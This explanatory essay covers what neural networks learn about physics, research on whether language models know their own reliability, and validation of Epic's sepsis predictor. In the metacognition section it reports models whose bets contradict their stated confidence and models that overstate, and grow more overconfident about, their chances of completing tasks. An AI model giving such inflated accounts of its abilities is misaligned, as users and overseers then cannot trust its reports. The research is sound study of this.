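One student may continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16 by doubling each number, while another may continue it with 14 by adding 2, then 4, then 6. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues test a network's inductive bias by teaching it a new task from a few examples and checking what it predicts for the remaining cases.

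The test is easiest to follow in one of their simpler worlds, where a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares and moves left, moves right or stays put:

1. Train a network on sequences of moves until it predicts only legal ones.
2. Label each square 0 or 1 at random, and pick 100 examples of move sequences, each with the label of the square where the counter ends up.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task, and have it label sequences it has not seen.
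4. Repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from a fresh copy of the network each time.
5. Compare the answers. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end on the second square, so they should always get the same label. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones.

All the moves the transformer predicted had been legal, but it scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

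An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit network, each on 100 values of a quantity calculated from the state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. It did badly on our own solar system, so they gave it thousands of other systems to learn from. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas:

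| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of these leave out distance. If *m*₁ is the planet's mass, the second gives practically the same force for every planet, because no planet in the simulation had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

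Symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find, even if no short formula fits well, so its five formulas don't mean that the network had five laws of gravity. The better evidence is a comparison with a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

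The network had little need to learn about forces during training. Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. A network that could continue an ellipse at the right speed would have predicted the positions just as well as one that calculated forces. Similarly, when the researchers asked a network trained on the board game Othello to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right, which was all its original task required.

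### Three changes to the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame three choices in how such networks are set up. One is the way the orbit network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. Training adjusted the numbers but only partly repaired this. Afterwards, a weighted sum of each bin's numbers accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit recovered this way appeared as four blurred clouds. A network with such poorly represented positions will struggle to work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Using fewer bins, or plain coordinates, solves this problem.

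When a network using plain coordinates predicts many steps ahead, it has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to work from imperfect inputs. It then predicted better than the version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

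But it still hadn't learned Newton's approach. That depended on how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the researchers could account for with a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers:

| Past positions visible | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it had to do something closer to Newton's calculation. For example, say a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in the simulation's units, and we see it every 0.2 units of time, first at (0.980, −0.199) and then at (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would go the same distance again in the same direction, to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199),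 which is correct to three decimal places.

The network with two positions contains accurate values of the force, but this is weaker than having discovered a law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't produce an equation, and that they had to know what to look for. The force may also be there almost automatically, because in the example anyone can recover it by subtracting the straight-line position from the predicted one. It should therefore be easy to find in any accurate network that keeps both past positions and its prediction in a readable form.

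The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Two positions were enough only because all their stars had the same mass. They show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it. In the original experiment the masses varied tenfold, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted the third accurately.

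*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) points out that a network can contain a quantity without using it. Chen and colleagues studied a network that predicts radar signals from recordings of a person's movements. By the Doppler law, the shift in the signal's frequency is proportional to the person's speed towards or away from the radar. They altered this speed in the recordings, checked whether the predicted shift changed in proportion, and traced which parts of the network carried the change. Half of the parts accounted for 91% of the network's agreement with the law. A similar experiment on the orbit networks would show more about whether they use the force than reading the force off them can.

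### Did the test erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal numbers. On unfamiliar solar systems, their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, perhaps because every star in the new examples had the same mass.

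This is good evidence that the original network contained more physics than its strange formulas suggest. But the estimates were still off by about 25% on average, and the best formula for them combined a 1/*r*² term with an unexplained sine term. Also, Internò and colleagues tested whether the information was in the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it when learning something new, which an engineer needs to know before adapting the network to another task.

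Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. Energy estimates made from one of these networks, left unchanged, were off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned the new task from scratch.

### Where the accuracy ends

If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions drop out of view. A network that uses only two positions can recover once it has seen two from after the burn. When measurements are noisy, the first network has the advantage. An error of 0.01 in the latest position becomes 0.02 when the second network extends the line through its two positions, whereas many such errors can cancel out over 100 positions.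 Liu and colleagues found that networks that saw more past positions made smaller errors over many steps. They speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

Each network will therefore fail under different conditions, and we can't identify those conditions from a high score on ordinary orbits. The problem extends beyond planets. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that a network can approximate an object's motion while violating the conservation of energy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied AI systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a pole hinged to a moving cart. Some did the task well even though their predictions were poor after only a few steps. In one system, the researchers removed the parts that had learned which actions lead to good results, so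 it had to plan from its predictions alone. Its performance on the cart and on a pendulum then collapsed when it worked from images.

Having the right law is still different from having a belief about one's own reliability. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from its expected path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury was slightly off course too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein showed in 1915 that Newton's law is slightly inaccurate that close to the Sun. The formula contains two masses and a distance, but no information about how often its predictions are right.

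A network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would calculate Mercury's path the same way as the Earth's, with no basis for treating its Mercury predictions as less reliable. But a program that modeled orbits only as ellipses could compare its old forecasts with telescope observations and use the results to decide when to warn astronomers that a forecast might be wrong. That program would come closer than the Newtonian network to having a belief in its own reliability, even with no representation of force.

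### Two perfect models

Scientists often hope to learn about the world by finding out which features an accurate network relies on and concluding that those features matter in nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, however accurate the network and however faithful the explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network does.

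Oh and Jin imagine two models that match a phenomenon on every possible input, though only the first works the way the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have an explanation that is perfectly faithful to it. A scientist who takes such an explanation as a description of nature will be right if it explains the first model and wrong if it explains the second, although her evidence is equally good in both cases. Since she is right only by luck in the first case, they deny that she has knowledge.

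Real models don't match a phenomenon everywhere, but the problem can arise even when the match is far from complete. Suppose that in every hospital where anyone can test a network, sick patients are X-rayed in one position and healthy patients in another, and the network diagnoses the disease from the position. More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to suspect it and X-ray a sick patient in the position normally used for healthy ones.

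Researchers could respond by building the right structure into the network from the start. Oh and Jin answer that the researchers would then have supplied the knowledge themselves, as Liu and colleagues partly did when they limited their network to two positions. This seems right, but explanations of networks can still suggest what to test. Oh and Jin accept that experiments and independent theory can then support a claim about nature.

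In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) also accept that none of this matters if we only want predictions. They describe a view common among AI researchers, that a model is valuable if it predicts accurately and efficiently, even if its picture of the physics is wrong. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, has no explicit equations for the movement of air, yet such models often beat traditional simulations. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, used bronze gears to predict eclipses. We would learn nothing about gravity from a faithful description of the gears, but the device was enough for someone who only wanted the date of the next eclipse.

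Shalyt and colleagues don't think physics should settle for predictors of this kind. Such predictors do best where data are plentiful, but new theories often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood. It is also harder to find a model's limits without an explanation of how it works. Still, the network that fits ellipses is the better choice for following a single planet through noisy observations, provided someone is watching for anything that could change the orbit.

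## The language model asked whether it knows the answer

A network that predicts orbits outputs only positions, so nobody can ask it how sure it is. A language model will usually answer that question with a number. But it has learned from text in which many people describe being sure or unsure, so it can produce similar sentences whatever is going on inside it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the view that all apparent self-monitoring in language models comes from copying such patterns. To test this view, researchers study how a model's answers vary and how it handles questions it may get wrong.

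### Calibration as a by-product

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are well calibrated when they answer open questions, although nobody had trained them to assess themselves.

The researchers asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, its confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model's most common answer will be right on 70% of such questions.

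Suppose instead that it is right only 60% of the time on those questions. In training, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If *q* is its confidence, the part of the average penalty that depends on *q* is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is 0.696 when *q* is 0.7 and falls to its lowest value, 0.673, when *q* is 0.6. The model could therefore reduce its penalty by slightly lowering the probability of its top answer whenever that probability was 70%. Training consists of making changes that reduce the penalty, so a well-trained base model should have few easy improvements of this kind left.

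Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. The rest of their explanation is less certain because it assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, which they have only partly proved. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the network must be able to work out, before producing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't need to work out which answer is correct. To make "Paris" less likely, for example, it must also allow for answers that begin with "It's".

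The researchers tested this explanation in more than 650 experiments, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and those with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so, like the forecaster who is calibrated whatever happens, it can be well calibrated while getting few answers right.

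Companies turn a base model into an assistant with further training, which often rewards answers that people prefer. This training doesn't reward accurate probabilities in the way the original training did, and many of the assistants in the study were overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of one model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At the ICLR conference in 2026, Nakkiran and colleagues said that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) systematically breaks calibration. The comparison of the three versions suggests that the effect depends on the kind of tuning, since imitation uses the same penalty as the original training.

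Step-by-step reasoning also made the models poorly calibrated on mathematics. The researchers had predicted this, because a model can't foresee the answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the answer 42 and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The model's confidence in 42 is 60%, but on problems like this the most common answer is nearly always right.

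The explanation also implies that calibration may fail on questions unlike the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

### Two games adapted from animal tests

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by collecting 50 answers, but this doesn't show that the model can use that confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists had given to animals. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, much as Hampton's monkeys could decline a test. The model's goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes some of the teammate's earlier answers, marked right or wrong.

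Ackerman had given each model the same questions in an ordinary test. A model that can use its own confidence should pass on the questions it got wrong there. But it might also pass on questions that would look hard to anybody, which is the problem of public cues that Hampton described. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, and number of numerals and symbols, and for human ratings of difficulty where he had them. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

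Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest remaining partial correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer was 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Few models showed an effect on all four sets.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, so correctness is a crude measure of its confidence. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman used entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one option and high when it is spread evenly. The correlation between entropy and the decision to pass reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the remaining variation that each measure accounts for, which is 9% for correctness and about 25% for entropy.

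Some models hardly ever passed, even when the teammate had been right in every example, and nearly all of OpenAI's models answered too often. Others used misleading cues, and several passed more often on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at these. The models' confidence may also have changed between the two tests, because they gave a different answer the second time on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone. It did so on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

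Critics of the dolphin experiment argued that an animal may decline simply because no other response is strong. A language model could pass for the same reason if the option to pass competes with the possible answers. Ackerman tried a version in which the model only had to indicate whether it would answer or pass, and some models still succeeded.

In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so for comparison he also told them that their answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after this neutral message and 60% after being told they were wrong. That is an increase of 40 percentage points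 out of a possible 80, so its score is a half. The best models scored about a half.

A model could also change its answer by picking at random, choosing something implausible or behaving more erratically. Ackerman checked for signs of these strategies in the models whose probabilities were available. Only three models, all made by OpenAI, scored higher on both sets of multiple-choice questions than any of these strategies could explain. But even these three changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. A person who could foresee her own answer would have the most trouble avoiding it when she was unsure what it would be. Perhaps the models didn't foresee their answers, and the ones they were unsure of were simply easier to change.

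### The answer that is wrong every time

Researchers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, ten open models estimated their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. The correlation between their estimates and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change in measurement, because the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

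In this study, a model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency is 1 if it puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. With four options this is 1 − *H*/ln 4, where *H* is the entropy. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
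|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Sure and wrong | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Torn between two | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| No idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

If a model's confidence follows its consistency, it will be as confident of Sydney in the second row as of Canberra in the first. A model with nine billion parameters showed a similar pattern when it was trained and tested on medical questions from different specialities. Its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong option. It never put its chance of being right below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its true chance was often lower.

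When the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test problems were very similar to its training problems. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when the researchers asked them about medicine and other sciences.

The researchers' explanation is that a network can detect how consistent its answer to a question is, whatever the subject, but has to learn from answers marked right or wrong to estimate how often it is right about a particular subject. They found that the network's activity halfway through its layers already carried the information about consistency, but much less of the information about accuracy.

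A model trained on many web pages that contain the same mistake may repeat it as consistently as it repeats a fact. Checking whether its answers agree is then no better a test of their accuracy than Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, which compared the gauge with itself.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model has special access to its own state, it should predict itself better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might have to name the second letter of the answer it would give to a question, without first giving that answer. The researchers trained one model to predict itself and a different model to predict the first, using the same examples.

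Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did. Llama 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with extra training, its predictions shifted with the new behaviour, although nobody had told it about the change. The advantage was limited to simple tasks, and models had difficulty predicting features of longer outputs, such as stories.

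Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested instead whether a model predicts the correctness of its own answers better than other models do. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model of similar size to predict their own correctness and each other's. When the models were given both the question and the answer, Qwen was better at predicting the correctness of both. It also scored higher on the underlying test, with 72% to Llama's 66%. When they were given only the question, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, with Llama right 69.35% of the time and Qwen 69.0%. Always predicting that Llama would be correct would have scored about 66%, so neither model had learned much from the questions, and a small advantage for Llama would have been hard to detect.

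These two findings are compatible. A model only has to work out its answer internally to give the second letter, and no other model will do this in quite the same way. It also needs information about the world to know whether the answer is correct, and another model may have more of that information. Similarly, a student can predict what she would write in an exam better than her teacher can, but the teacher may be better at judging whether it is right.

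Past results can be more useful than any special access a model has to its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained a single model on the marked answers of eight others. It predicted whether their answers were correct better than eight models that each specialised in one of them, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Knowing which model had given an answer made little difference, but the answer's wording helped considerably.

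Later studies disagree about whether models have special access to their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they could read their own past results, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19 on average, but an outside model that read the same results reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test like Binder's, in which models trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

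*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. This may show self-knowledge. But an explanation is also a sample of the model's reasoning, so it could reveal the model's habits even if the model had no access to them.

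### Saying one thing and betting another

A model's claims about what it knows can look better than they are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% correctly, so its claims would have matched more often if it had always claimed to know.

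Park and colleagues therefore compared how often a model claims to know the answer to questions it gets right and to questions it gets wrong. They converted each rate to a number of standard deviations and subtracted the second from the first. The result, called *d*′, is 0 if the claims carry no information, about 1 if they are moderately informative and 2.5 or more if they are nearly perfect.

| Model | Questions right | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | *d*′ |
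|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The last two rows show the same small model before and after Park and colleagues trained it to recognise what it knows. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and moved it towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points if it claimed to know the answer and was right, none if it claimed to know and was wrong, and one point whenever it didn't claim to know. It therefore couldn't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose and admitting ignorance. The improvement extended to invented facts that the researchers had taught the model beforehand, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise familiar trivia. The improvement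 could still depend on how consistent the model's answers are, since a model that has learned an invented fact will tend to repeat it.

Good estimates are useful only if the model acts on them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely future events were. They then showed the models prediction market odds, gave them imaginary money and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. If a model puts the chance of an event at 60% and the market puts it at 40%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured in at most 79% of cases, and some of the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

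A sensible forecaster might revise her estimate after seeing the market's odds. But if she moved from 60% to 50%, an event priced at 40% would still be worth betting on. She would have to drop below 40% to bet against it. The bets weren't random either, because each model usually took the same side when the researchers changed how it should value its winnings. Something other than the models' stated confidence was guiding their bets.

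In another test, the models could use a search tool that always gave the correct answer. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but in several cases there was almost no link. When a user told them they were wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they had been sure of and defended others they had doubted. Across all the tests, better calibrated models were hardly more consistent in their actions than the rest, with an average correlation of 0.17.

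Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a different conclusion about how models act. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short computer programs. A model earned a dollar for a success, lost a dollar for a failure, and could turn any contract down. They found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but that those stated chances were too high.

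The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision on each contract, while Pal and colleagues' search test asked for them in separate conversations. A model's decision may be more likely to fit its estimate when it gives both in the same conversation. Barkan and colleagues also inferred each model's caution from the same decisions they were judging, which makes it easier to find those decisions rational.

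Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated how many programming tasks it would complete. In longer tasks, where a model could run programs and look at files, they asked it for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve.

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, and companies have released far more capable ones since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier results don't clearly show how the newest models would do. Newer models tended to do better in Ackerman's games, but Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could complete. The exceptions were the Claude models, whose estimates improved from one version to the next.

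### Is any of this a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief. A model can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically, and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
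- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across different subjects, so that researchers can find it in new ones.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Researchers look for such states with probes, simple programs that use a network's internal numbers to estimate whether the network treats a sentence as true. One probe was right more than 80% of the time on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, so they don't think accuracy alone is enough to identify such a state.

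Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. For example, a model might advise someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter the state that seems to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. The result is harder to interpret if the model's goal is unknown, because a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest person does.

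Some sceptics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, and as a result they form true beliefs about many things. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a language model could have beliefs.

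Other philosophers would object to looking inside the model at all, because in decision theory we can work out what someone believes from her choices, whatever is going on in her head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this for people but thought that language models did too little for their behaviour to be a good guide. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks and make decisions with consequences. Judged by their bets, Pal's models may have had fairly stable beliefs about the future, but these were not the beliefs they stated.

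The demand for uniformity is also questionable, since a mind could track the truth differently for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they include it partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. They also mention weak evidence that current models don't meet it, because the pattern that marks a statement about cities as true can change when the statement is phrased negatively.

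They wrote their criteria for beliefs about the world, but the criteria can also be applied to a model's confidence in its own answers. This confidence is usually more accurate than chance, though often too high. Its coherence is doubtful, because Pal and colleagues measured confidence in several ways and the measures differed in how well they matched the models' accuracy and actions. It isn't a uniform measure of whether an answer is right, since trained models' confidence follows accuracy on familiar questions and the consistency of their answers on others. It is more uniform as a measure of how settled an answer is.

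The evidence that models use their confidence is mixed. In the Delegate Game, confidence modestly affected what the models did. The models trained to predict their own accuracy provide no evidence of use, because the training left them unable to answer questions, so their confidence was in effect a forecast of the original model's accuracy. The experiments give good evidence of a confidence signal in some models and much weaker evidence of a belief in their own reliability.

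A belief in one's own reliability must also cover more than the question at hand. One test for such a general belief is whether it changes when the results go against it. Accuracy is the wrong test, because even a gambler with a worthless system believes he is reliable.

Barkan's contracts come closest to testing this. The researchers chose them so that each model could complete half, and the model could see how all its earlier attempts had turned out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but was accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do, so it seems to have become more cautious in general. But its stated chance of success fell much less than its willingness to accept, and after eight contracts every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. Unlike Russell's chicken, which could not represent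 its thousand feedings as a sample, these models had the sample in writing, but most made too little use of it.

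## The hospital alarm that cannot say why it should be trusted

A language model will give a number when someone asks how sure it is, but many predictors that people rely on at work give no estimate of their own reliability. One of them predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released a program that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every fifteen minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. A nurse who receives an alert can see that the patient's score is high, but she has to find out from another source how often such alerts are right.

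Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis has a higher score than one who won't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic put the AUC of its sepsis model between 0.76 and 0.83, based on tests at three sites.

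### The test in Michigan

The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. They looked back at 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more raised an alert:

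| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in good time, so about one alert in 38 could have led to earlier treatment. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, never giving a warning would have been correct more often (93% of the time, compared with 80%).

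Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, blamed the gap on how Epic had built the model. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had trained it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can do well by following what doctors already suspect, and this model's inputs included antibiotic orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

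Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by Epic's definition of sepsis, but he didn't think that definition was useful to hospitals or patients.

### What replaced the model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The original gave each input a fixed weight, while the new one combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to local data. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its definition of sepsis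 differs from the 2021 study's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.63.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy in the Mass General Brigham hospitals for nearly six months without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version that Epic supplies without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. The last column of the table gives the number of patients or alerts that staff would have to check to find one case:

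| Second version of the model | Scored by | AUC | Checks per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems, tuned | Patient | 0.82–0.92 | 4–8 |
| Four health systems, tuned | Prediction, 12 hours ahead | 0.75–0.85 | 21–35 |
| Mass General Brigham, tuned | Patient | 0.89 | 9 |
| Boston area, untuned | Patient | 0.86 | 7 |
| Boston area, untuned | Prediction, 8 hours ahead | 0.62 | 25 |

Scoring the model once per patient makes it look better than it does to the staff who use it. For a patient who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, but staff can't know in advance which eight hours those will be. Patients without sepsis also typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for those with it, so they had fewer chances to set off a false alarm. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether a high score was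 followed by sepsis within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The model's second version is clearly better than the first, but a hospital can't use any one of these figures to predict how well it will work there.

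### How accuracy can fall without a sign in the model

Epic's choice of definition explains some of the gap between its own figures and later ones, but probably not all of it. Patel and colleagues list results from a single study of nine hospitals, where the original model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Differences in definition can't easily explain such a spread within one study, but distribution shift probably can.

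*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways patients' data can drift away from the data a model learned from. A hospital may install new record software that stores the same facts in a different format. Wealthier people, with different illnesses, may move into the neighbourhood. If a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, many more people may ask their doctors about it.

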